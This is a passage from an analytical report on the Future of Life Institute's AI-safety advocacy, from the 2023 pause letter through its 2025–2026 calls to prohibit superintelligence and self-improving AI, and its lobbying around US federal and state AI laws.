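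### Whose interests did it serve?

Elon Musk, a past FLI donor, signed the letter. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, and he had registered a new AI company, xAI, the same month. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued that a pause would let the companies where many signatories worked catch up with OpenAI. Tegmark called the idea that Musk was trying to slow a competitor "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. No evidence contradicts this, though Musk clearly stood to gain from a pause.

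Jaan Tallinn's position deserved at least as much attention, because he was both an FLI director and an investor in Anthropic. A pause at GPT-4's level would have given Anthropic time to catch up, but it would also have stopped the company from going further. Six months after the letter was published, FLI quoted Tallinn among the letter's "most prominent signatories" and identified him only as a co-founder of Skype and Kazaa. It should have said he was also an FLI director.

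### What followed

By May 30, FLI itself saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" (Future of Life Institute, *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps*, 2023). In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Tegmark told Albergotti (2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his key goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. In March, however, FLI had said its "central hope" was that the companies would pause and coordinate, though it also said the call could build political will. People often ask for more than they expect to get, but Tegmark's later account conveniently lets the letter count as a success even though the companies did not pause.

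BBC Radio 4 led its six o'clock news with the letter, and most major American news outlets covered it. The main international standards bodies issued a reply, and FLI says UNESCO used the letter to press governments to act faster on its AI ethics principles. The best evidence that the letter reached people writing laws came in April, when a group of European Parliament members working on the AI Act, including both lead negotiators, published a letter of their own. They rejected some of FLI's more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they called for a summit.

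FLI's broader claims are harder to support. FLI said in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", and listed congressional hearings, White House meetings and a stronger draft of the EU law among the events that followed. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already put AI on politicians' agendas. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and other industry leaders who had not signed FLI's letter signed this statement, and officials may have found a warning from the companies themselves more persuasive.

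The polls have a similar problem. Tegmark said that opinion polls had changed after the letter and that two thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, but he cited no comparable polls from before March 2023, which would be needed to show a change. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023) links to a poll from April 3, less than a week after the letter came out. Worries that pollsters could measure that soon probably predated the letter, which may have done more to prompt polling about a pause than to increase support for one.

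Six months after the letter, FLI called for compulsory registration of large computing clusters and for licenses to release powerful systems. In the same statement, Marcus said, "No new laws have passed." A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit and the EU AI Act, but did not claim that the letter had caused them. He wrote that the companies had, if anything, "sped up", and that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside".

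### What it did for FLI

The letter made FLI much better known. Its newsletter had just over 25,000 subscribers when the letter came out (Akhil, 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*) and now has over 70,000, though three years of growing interest in AI must account for some of the increase. Tegmark later submitted a written statement to a Senate forum on AI.

Fame brought FLI little money, and outside gifts stayed small in 2023 and 2024. Its staff and advertising grew rapidly later, with Lightcone's money.

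FLI had been writing open letters since 2015, and the pause letter continued that practice. FLI published another in October 2023, on licensing AI, and one with The Elders in February 2024, about several threats to humanity. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence drew more than 134,000 signatures. The Elders letter has 2,672, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Famous names were evidently not enough to attract signatures on that scale, and the pause letter probably owed much of its success to coming out two weeks after GPT-4.

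## How did its demands move from principles to prohibition?

In 2017 FLI asked developers to handle superintelligence carefully, and by 2025 it was calling for a prohibition on building it. But its demands did not become uniformly stricter. The most detailed version of the prohibition would allow much larger models than the 2023 pause letter would have.

### From good intentions to licenses

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are not binding, and FLI proposed no way of checking whether anyone followed them. Two of the 23 principles concern the most powerful systems. One requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI designed to improve or copy itself rapidly, and the other allows developers to build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Both assume that developers may build such systems. FLI kept only principles that at least 90% of the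 conference participants supported, and a ban could not have reached that threshold because the participants included AI company researchers.

The pause letter was the first of these texts to ask anyone to stop. It asked AI labs to pause for six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't. It also said that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable, a condition that attracted less attention than the six-month pause. The Future of Life Institute didn't say who "we" were, and the same problem arose again in 2025.

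FLI then turned to governments, asking in an April 2023 policy paper for outside certification before release and for strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. That October, it published an open letter on licensing with Encode Justice, the policy group now called Encode, asking for three US policies. Normally a company can sell a product until someone shows that it is dangerous, but under licensing the company must first show that it is safe. A license requirement therefore already prohibits sales, with exceptions for companies that obtain a license. Strict liability doesn't prohibit sales but makes dangerous products more costly to sell. FLI was still working on it in July 2026, when it published a policy paper on holding AI companies accountable for catastrophic harm.

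### What Aguirre would forbid

The most detailed plan for a ban is in Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which he first posted in November 2023 and last revised in March 2025. He argued that humanity should "close the gates" to both AGI and superintelligence.

Aguirre defines AGI by three properties: autonomy (acting without a person directing each step), generality (competence across many kinds of task) and intelligence (skill at those tasks). A program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent, but it is narrow and acts only when asked. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. He would allow such systems, and even systems strong in two of the properties, with suitable safeguards. He would forbid systems strong in all three "until we can guarantee they are secure", in the words of the essay's website, *Keep The Future Human*. The AI agents that now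 write most of Anthropic's code arguably have all three, so his rule might already cover products on sale.

A system's autonomy and generality are hard to measure before it exists, so Aguirre's ban limits computation, which regulators can count because the largest models need huge numbers of specialized chips that very few companies can make. In his sample rules, no one may use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to train a model, or more than 10^20 operations per second to run one. The training cap is a hundred times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. A hundred thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion operations per second, would reach the cap on running. Aguirre needs this second cap because a finished model can do more with more computation, and because a company could otherwise run a legally trained model extremely fast or as a vast number of copies.

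The caps would take effect in stages. The US government would first ask companies to stop training runs above the limit and require them to register any run above 10^25 operations. Chip makers would then build controls into their hardware, so that large clusters reported their total computation and needed regular permission from a remote authority to keep working. Finally, the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would create an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. It could lower the caps as better methods got more out of each operation, or raise them if developers could guarantee safety.

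Below the caps, developers would face safety standards that get stricter with each of the three properties a system has. Strict liability would apply to systems that combine all three, which gives companies a financial reason to leave one out. Everything else would remain legal. Aguirre calls this "Tool AI" and expects it to support an enormous industry, from medicine to consumer products.

Aguirre wanted a much longer halt than FLI had requested in its 2023 pause letter, but with a much higher limit on computing power. FLI had asked labs to stop at the level of GPT-4, while his training cap is roughly fifty times the usual outside estimate of the computing power used to train that model.

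The plan is weakest where it treats computation as a measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations, so the agency would have to keep lowering the caps, and companies that had built legally under the old caps would resist every cut. The guarantee would also be very hard to provide. Aguirre hopes for mathematical proof that a system has certain properties, such as that a person can always shut it down. Programmers can prove simple properties of fairly short programs, but nobody can yet do this for a whole AI model. He thinks AI that writes proofs may eventually make it possible.

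### The 2025 statement

FLI's 30-word Statement on Superintelligence includes hardly any of this detail. FLI released it on October 22, 2025, the day Bloomberg Law published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, lasting at least until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep control. They name no government and don't say whether they want a law, a treaty or something else.

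The ban is narrower than Aguirre's because it leaves out AGI. Its threshold is also unclear. FLI's press release, by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a lower threshold than the usual "essentially all". A company would want to know which one applied before starting a training run.

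The two conditions raise harder problems. Scientists would have to reach a consensus about a machine that nobody is allowed to build, so they would have no direct evidence of how it behaves. Studying theory and smaller systems might be enough, but a cautious minority could always argue that the machine itself would behave differently. It is also unclear which scientists count. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that want to build it, and leaving them out would be as controversial as including them. An international scientific panel could perhaps judge whether there was a consensus, and the UN now has a panel for AI, but the signatories did not propose this.

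Public buy-in is even vaguer. It could mean a vote in a legislature, a referendum or a run of favorable polls, and the public could be Americans or everyone on Earth. If polls are the test, both sides can campaign to change the result, and FLI already pays for advertising about AI. The prohibition also would not end automatically when both conditions were met, because the signatories said only that it should not end sooner.

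According to the Center for AI Safety, critics including Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work and pointed out that one would be hard to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that statements of consensus motivate people to work out the details. That is a fair defense of a first step, but it would be more convincing if FLI had followed the statement with a draft law or treaty specifying who decides.

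FLI does not appear to have answered Ball directly. The closest its press release comes is a quotation from Stuart Russell, a signatory, who called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. On his reading, it resembles a licensing system in which nobody yet qualifies. This interpretation is sensible, but it does not fit well with a text that calls for a "prohibition". Aguirre's essay answers Ball better, since it at least names an agency that could lift the limits.

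FLI released a national poll with the statement. According to Hardin, 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the "status quo of unregulated development". Tegmark used the last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95% includes people who were unsure. If the 64% and the 5% answered the same question, nearly a third of respondents chose neither position.

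### The 2026 declaration

In March 2026 FLI and a broad coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a list of 33 principles. Several come from the Asilomar principles. The sentence "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" appears in both texts, and the principle on sharing AI's economic benefits is almost the same in both.

In 2017 FLI wanted strict controls on AI that improves itself. In 2026 the coalition said that developers must not design AI that can "autonomously self-improve", copy itself, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. This prohibition was unconditional. The coalition also repeated the 2025 prohibition on superintelligence, with one small change to the condition for lifting it. Scientists would now have to agree that superintelligence "can" be built safely, rather than that it "will" be. The new wording is easier to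 satisfy, because a scientist could think safe superintelligence possible without trusting any particular company to build it.

Other principles would make developers legally liable for defects and executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm. The principles don't bind the signatories, who agree only "with the spirit" of them in the PDF version, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). This may explain how Mustafa Suleyman, who set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft in 2025, could sign.

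| Text | Main demand | Addressed to | Binding? | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principles, 2017 | Develop powerful AI safely and for everyone | Mainly developers | No | Nothing to lift |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | AI labs, then governments | Only if governments stepped in | At least six months, used to write safety rules |
| Licensing and liability proposals, 2023 | Prove safety before release and pay for harm | Governments | Yes, by law | A license for each system |
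| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | No AI strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Governments, starting with the US | Yes, through law and chips | Guarantees of safety, accepted by an international agency |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence | Nobody named | Yes, by unstated means | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | The same, plus no self-improving AI | Companies and lawmakers | Not without new laws | The same two conditions for superintelligence, nothing for self-improvement |

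FLI also polled 1,004 likely voters in February, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe (*Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI*, 2026). The rise from 64% in the earlier poll does not show that opinion hardened, because that poll covered the general public, while this one asked likely voters to choose between opposing statements. Such pairs tend to produce lopsided results when one option sounds reckless. Voters preferred human control with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI by 80% to 10%, but few people would describe their own view as the second option.

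### A halt to self-improvement

For the rest of 2026, FLI concentrated on recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. In June, Anthropic warned of the dangers and suggested that companies consider slowing down. FLI replied with *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026), which was friendly apart from a reminder that nobody had heeded the 2023 letter. Aguirre said the company's warning "should give everyone hope".

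In September, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed such calls but said that every country must immediately do four things:

- license AI systems both before development and before release;
- make AI companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for their executives;
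- halt the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement";
- shut companies out of the market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements.

Four days later, FLI's policy director responded to the heads of state in milder terms. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) wanted countries to press companies to limit self-improvement "until the research to make it safe has been done". He opposed any liability shield for the companies and asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify compliance with a future deal between the United States and China. Without such hardware, neither country could be sure the other was obeying the caps Aguirre proposes.

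FLI and 21 other organizations signed AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published the same day as Aguirre's demands. At least four of the others had received FLI grants. The signatories asked governments to agree on a common threshold for self-improvement and have independent experts verify it, because companies currently set and judge their own limits.

FLI was therefore asking for a halt and a limit in the same week. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, so a strict halt could outlaw the way leading companies now work, while a limit might affect only systems that run the whole research process without people. FLI has not said exactly what it wants prohibited, and governments can't enforce a rule until someone defines what it covers.

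### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and concluded that it is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organized the statement, not FLI, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The contact addresses on the statement's website also belong to the center. Tegmark, Aguirre and Jason Van Beek, who runs FLI's government affairs work, signed as individuals. About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*.

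FLI promoted the signed statement the same day in its own release, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In it, Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on self-improvement, five months after Aguirre had found hope in Anthropic's warning. FLI also quoted the signatories as wanting to "curb Anthropic's political influence", but those words do not appear in the published text and may come from an earlier draft.

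Some of the evidence against Anthropic is strong. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. In its filing for the share sale, it disclosed that Claude writes more than 90% of its code and said that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration by AI. But Tegmark's charge that the company wears "two faces", one public and one private, fits the filing poorly, because a share prospectus is a public document. A company can also consistently want everyone to slow down while refusing to slow down alone. Critics can still reasonably say that a company with that view should not advertise its speed to investors.

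Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's five directors, is an investor in Anthropic, which raises the worry that he might soften FLI's treatment of the company. The attack shows that if he tried, he didn't succeed. FLI's release doesn't mention his investment, but it should have, because he could gain or lose from the share sale it discussed.

### Why the demands hardened

Buterin's money does little to explain what FLI demanded. It came in 2021, and for the next two years FLI asked for audits, developer duties and then a temporary pause. A 30-word statement also costs almost nothing to write. The money helped FLI publicize its demands and may have made it bolder, since it no longer needed gifts from people who wanted AI companies to succeed.

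Faster progress in AI explains more of the change in FLI's demands. In 2017 FLI listed self-improvement under "longer-term issues", and as late as 2019 Tegmark thought it hopeless to try to stop technology. By 2026 Anthropic was reporting that AI did much of the company's development work. FLI's attention shifted from superintelligence to self-improvement closely in line with this progress, since self-improvement is the most likely quick route to superintelligence and regulators could act on it now.

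Broken or missing promises probably mattered about as much. Aguirre posted the first version of his essay less than eight months after the labs ignored the pause letter, and Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitments gave FLI another example. But disappointment cannot fully explain the shift, because FLI was already seeking binding duties in Brussels in 2021, before the labs had rejected any pause.

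The change of audience best explains why FLI's demands became vaguer as they became stricter. FLI wrote the Asilomar Principles with AI researchers, who would not have signed a ban. In 2025 it wanted signatures from people as politically far apart as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. They could agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet, but some of them would probably not have signed a call for an international agency with power over American chips.

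## What has it sought from Congress and the US states?

FLI has asked Congress since 2023 to license the most powerful AI systems. As of December 2026, no federal law requires a company even to assess a model's risks before releasing it. But California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mainly require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. FLI backed this kind of law, but other groups, some of them with FLI's money, did most of the work to get the laws passed.

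### What Tegmark told the senators

In fall 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed meetings on AI with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Tegmark was one of 23 experts at the second meeting, on October 24, along with investor Marc Andreessen and several technology executives, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*.

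Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, divided AI into narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems and "uncontrollable" ones, by which he meant superintelligence. He argued that the first two kinds could deliver nearly all the benefits people hope for, so nobody needed to build the third. But he treated superintelligence as uncontrollable by definition, because it would far exceed human abilities. That definition does not settle whether people could control it, which many AI developers and their critics disagree about.

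Tegmark mainly asked for licensing, with independent audits before release and the burden of proof on the developer. The government would refuse to license uncontrollable AI until it was "absolutely certain" that the safeguards were sufficient. He compared this to the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but the agency accepts drugs whose benefits outweigh their risks and does not require certainty. For superintelligence, his proposal amounted to a ban, two years before FLI's public statement calling for one.

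He also repeated FLI's earlier calls for a federal AI authority, developer liability, oversight of large-scale computing, and more money for safety research. He asked Congress to make clear that Section 230, which protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, does not cover AI-generated text or images.

Tegmark used the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to persuade senators who worried about slowing down American companies. He said better regulation could have prevented the accident, and that the public reaction to it stopped new reactors for 30 years. This was a good argument for that audience, though he overstated it. Orders for American reactors had already collapsed in the mid-1970s, when costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected.

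Tegmark told the Washington Examiner that he tried to bring up superintelligence at the meeting, but a fellow speaker recommended leaving it out. In May 2024, the four senators published a roadmap that proposed spending $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense. It did not propose a licensing system.

### Lobbyists and what they cost

FLI had lobbyists in Washington before Schumer invited Tegmark. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute*, based on the disclosures that lobbyists must file with Congress, lists eight bills that FLI lobbied on earlier.

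| Bills | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 133 | Federal spending for 2021 | Became law in December 2020 |
| S. 1260, H.R. 4521 | Research funding and competition with China | Congress passed parts of both in H.R. 4346 |
| H.R. 4346 | The CHIPS and Science Act | Became law in August 2022 |
| H.R. 4505, H.R. 8256, S. 4664, S. 2321 | Budgets for commerce, justice and science, 2022 to 2024 | Congress folded these budgets into larger spending laws |

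Most of these bills are about funding. The commerce budgets pay for NIST, the US standards agency. According to InfluenceWatch, FLI's federal aims in this period were more funding for AI safety research and a stronger version of NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. FLI was still asking the US government to pay for research while it urged the EU to regulate companies.

One of FLI's lobbyists, Tony Samp, had been a senior adviser to Heinrich. He was also the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. That connection may have helped FLI get senators' attention, although the man behind the pause letter was an obvious person to invite. Samp's firm, DLA Piper, has also represented OpenAI.

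FLI later hired Dentons, the law firm that had represented it in the Nya Dagbladet affair. In its registration, Dentons described the work only as advocacy on "artificial intelligence policy issues", according to ProPublica. Its filings for FLI total about $450,000 through March 2026, according to Congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying data. In February 2026 FLI also became a client of BG Advocacy, a Los Angeles firm.

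AI companies spend much more than FLI on federal lobbying. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024. Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000 for the same years, and its 2024 spending alone was more than the total Dentons had reported for FLI. About one in four federal lobbyists now works on AI, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026).

The comparison understates FLI's lobbying, because the companies' totals include their own employees' lobbying, while the Dentons figure covers only what FLI paid one outside firm. FLI's staff page lists a chief government affairs officer, a head of US policy, a chief state affairs officer, a state engagement specialist and a labor organizer. FLI also gives grants to groups that lobby. The best source for its yearly lobbying spending would be Schedule C of its tax return, which has to include staff time.

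### California's veto and the law that followed

The first big fight in the states was over SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down completely and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as helping someone carry out an attack that killed many people or did $500 million in damage.

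FLI supported SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After lawmakers weakened the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did equal harm. His objection also applies to FLI's own proposals, which usually rely on the amount of computation. But a law that covered small models would have burdened thousands of companies and universities, and critics were already complaining about the bill's effect on start-ups.

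Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's much lighter replacement. Its main requirements apply to companies that train models above the same computing threshold and earn more than $500 million a year.

Suppose such a company has a new model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The company must already have published a plan on its website explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. When the company releases the model, it must publish a report summarizing these tests. If something goes badly wrong, it has 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to tell the authorities if people are in immediate danger. It may not punish employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. The state can fine it up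 to $1 million for each violation.

However, the company writes the plan and decides how much risk is acceptable. California can punish it for lying about its tests or ignoring its plan, but SB 53 does not bar it from releasing the model. Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether the release itself was unreasonable. SB 53 also dropped the audits, so the state and the public depend largely on whistleblowers and what the company reports.

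Encode, a policy group that FLI has funded, co-sponsored both bills. Encode describes its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as "a central figure" behind SB 53. FLI's support for Encode may have helped the bills more than FLI's own statements did. But Encode had other funders, and FLI's funding does not show that it chose which bills Encode sponsored.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. As passed, the bill would have required developers to publish plans and to hold back models that posed unreasonable risks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #57*. Technology companies lobbied against it for the rest of the year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that lawmakers rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the rule on holding back models and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. New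 York still kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, which is shorter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers.

FLI's newsletter covered the new law, but there is little evidence that FLI had much influence on its wording. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the law, and Hochul's office and the technology industry had the most influence on the final text.

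Illinois came closer to what FLI wanted. In May 2026 its legislature passed SB 315, which requires outside audits, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The rest of the bill mirrors provisions in the California and New York laws, according to Perlo (2026), in *USA*. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that companies must also publish frameworks explaining how they follow industry safety standards.

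FLI's newsletter called the Illinois measure "America's strongest AI safety bill", which is fair, since it requires audits and neither California nor New York does. FLI had failed to get mandatory independent approval into the EU AI Act, and Newsom's veto had blocked audits in California. But auditors can only report the problems they find, while a licensing authority could refuse permission to release the model. How useful the audits are will also depend on who pays the auditors and how much the companies let them see.

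Similar bills have spread to Republican states. Encode and the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, registered lobbyists in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. The bills there would make companies publish safety plans. The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, a hostile newsletter article, says that Utah's bill copied SB 53 almost word for word and uses FLI's funding of Encode to argue that Encode is not neutral. FLI has disclosed that funding, but it does not show that FLI directed the campaign in Utah. Advocacy groups of every kind copy bills from one state to another.

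### Deepfakes

FLI has also campaigned for laws on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. In *Communications*, FLI says it wants lawmakers to "disrupt the AI-driven deepfake supply chain". That chain can include the company that trains an image model, the site that hosts it, the app that uses it to undress people in photographs and the social network where the pictures spread. Most laws punish only the person who makes or posts the picture, who is often anonymous or abroad.

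In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, the main federal law on the subject. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. It places no duties on the companies that make the AI models. Many other groups, including victims' organizations, had pressed for the law, and nobody seems to have shown that FLI's campaign changed its text.

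### The attempts to override state laws

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to preempt those laws, which means replacing or blocking them with federal law. They reasonably argue that AI companies sell the same model in every state, and that complying with fifty sets of rules would be expensive, especially for small companies. Opponents reply that Congress has passed almost nothing to replace state laws, so preemption would leave companies largely unregulated.

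In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. FLI opposed the provision, as did 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Anthropic also lobbied against it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized it in a New York Times opinion article, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The provision would almost certainly have failed without FLI's opposition.

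Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to the annual defense bill and failed again. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) describes as an attempt to bar states from regulating AI. A president can't repeal state laws, so he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

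Congress returned to the question in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In exchange, the leading developers would face audits twice a year. Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the 269-page draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

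A Senate draft in September offered supporters of regulation more. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the government block models it considered unsafe. This is closer to FLI's licensing proposal than anything else Congress has seriously discussed. The main difference is that a company would not have to wait for approval, as it would under licensing, and could go ahead unless officials noticed the danger in time. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

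Two days after Stan's article, FLI and 19 other organizations sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by one of the signatories, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government instead of by companies. They also wanted any federal law to be a "floor" that states could exceed. At least two of the other signatories, Encode and the Institute for Family Studies, have received FLI grants, but others are long-established groups that don't depend on FLI, such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause.

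The signatories did not ask for a prohibition on superintelligence or for licenses. They called their demands a minimum, so FLI did not contradict itself by signing. But the letter shows what FLI is willing to propose to senators when it needs allies, and it is much closer to the Illinois law than to FLI's public campaign. The state laws are similar, which weakens the case for preemption, since a large developer that complies with Illinois's law has already done much of what California and New York require.

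### Working with Republicans

FLI has tried to avoid looking like an ally of the Democrats. Jason Van Beek, its chief government affairs officer, used to work for John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who now leads the Senate. When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in early 2025, FLI wrote its proposals to appeal to the president. It warned that AI beyond human control would threaten the authority of the presidency. It asked the administration to keep AI free of ideological agendas and to protect American workers from being replaced. It also wanted a moratorium on systems that could escape human control.

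The plan, published in July 2025, did not include a moratorium. Trump's advisers mostly wanted faster development and fewer rules, but they did include research on how to understand and control AI systems, and government testing of advanced models for national security risks. Many others had recommended the same things, so it is hard to credit FLI with them. The advisers' demand for AI free of ideological bias reflected a view the administration already held.

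FLI had a clearer success in Florida. According to its *Media room*, FLI announced on March 9, 2026, that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed state agencies to work with it on a training curriculum for crisis counselors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI. Both projects are aimed at dangerous companion apps, chatbots that act as a user's friend or romantic partner. DeSantis, a Republican, had publicly opposed federal preemption, so he and FLI shared an interest.

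Neither project restricts what a company can sell. The form could still be useful, because nobody has good figures on how often chatbots contribute to suicides or other crises, and lawmakers might act on such figures. Its value will depend on whether people use it, whether anyone checks the reports and whether Florida publishes the results. The partnership is not closely related to existential risk, but it gives FLI a record of practical work with a prominent conservative, which may help it with Republican lawmakers who care more about children than about superintelligence.

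### Which laws did FLI shape?

In the United States, FLI has supported far more laws than it has written. The table sorts the main measures by the evidence for FLI's role in them.

| Measure | FLI's known part | Influence on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Florida order, 2026 | Named partner of the state | Direct, but it is an order and not a law |
| CHIPS and Science Act and federal budgets, 2020 to 2023 | Paid lobbyists | Possible, but no known clause |
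| SB 1047 and SB 53, California | Supported the effort and funded a co-sponsor | Indirect at most |
| RAISE Act, New York | Covered it in its newsletter | None known |
| SB 315, Illinois | Praised it | None known |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Campaigned on the same problem | None known |
| Defeat of the ten-year freeze, 2025 | One of many opponents | Very small |

The clearest case of a legislature adopting a measure that FLI helped develop is still California's 2018 resolution on the Asilomar Principles, which was nonbinding and predated Buterin's gift. FLI may have done more in private than the public record shows, since lobbyists rarely publish the wording they suggest to legislators. But groups that sponsor state bills usually say so, and FLI was not among the sponsors of the main AI safety bills.

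FLI has recently begun to work through the courts as well. It employs a litigation strategist, and it reported in its newsletter in 2026 that it had opened an "AI litigation hub" and filed a brief in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI. Such briefs don't count as lobbying under tax law.

### A body that can lobby more

By 2024 FLI was large enough that its lobbying allowance had reached the $1 million yearly ceiling the numerical test sets for charities, so its growth in 2025 barely raised the allowance. An organization under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, usually called a social welfare organization, has no such ceiling. Lobbying can be its main activity, and it can also support candidates if doing so isn't its primary purpose. Donors can't deduct their gifts to it.

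Future of Life Action and Research (FLARE) is a 501(c)(4) organization. It was still new in spring 2025, when it and the Future of Life Foundation advertised for someone to set up its bank accounts and legal compliance. The foundation's job advertisement, *Nonprofit Operations Manager & 501(c)(4) Specialist*, calls FLARE an "advocacy organization". The new employee would help decide which activities belonged in FLARE and which in the charity. FLI would formally employ anyone hired in the United States, because the organizations share staff.

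FLARE can therefore lobby more freely than FLI, but only if it has the right kind of funding. If a charity such as FLI or Lightcone pays for FLARE's lobbying, that spending counts against the charity's own limit. FLI would also have to charge FLARE for the staff it lends. To lobby on a large scale, FLARE needs donors willing to give without a tax deduction, and FLI cannot simply use Buterin's gift to fund that lobbying. FLARE does not seem to have published who funds it or which bills it has worked on.

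### Federal policy at the end of 2026

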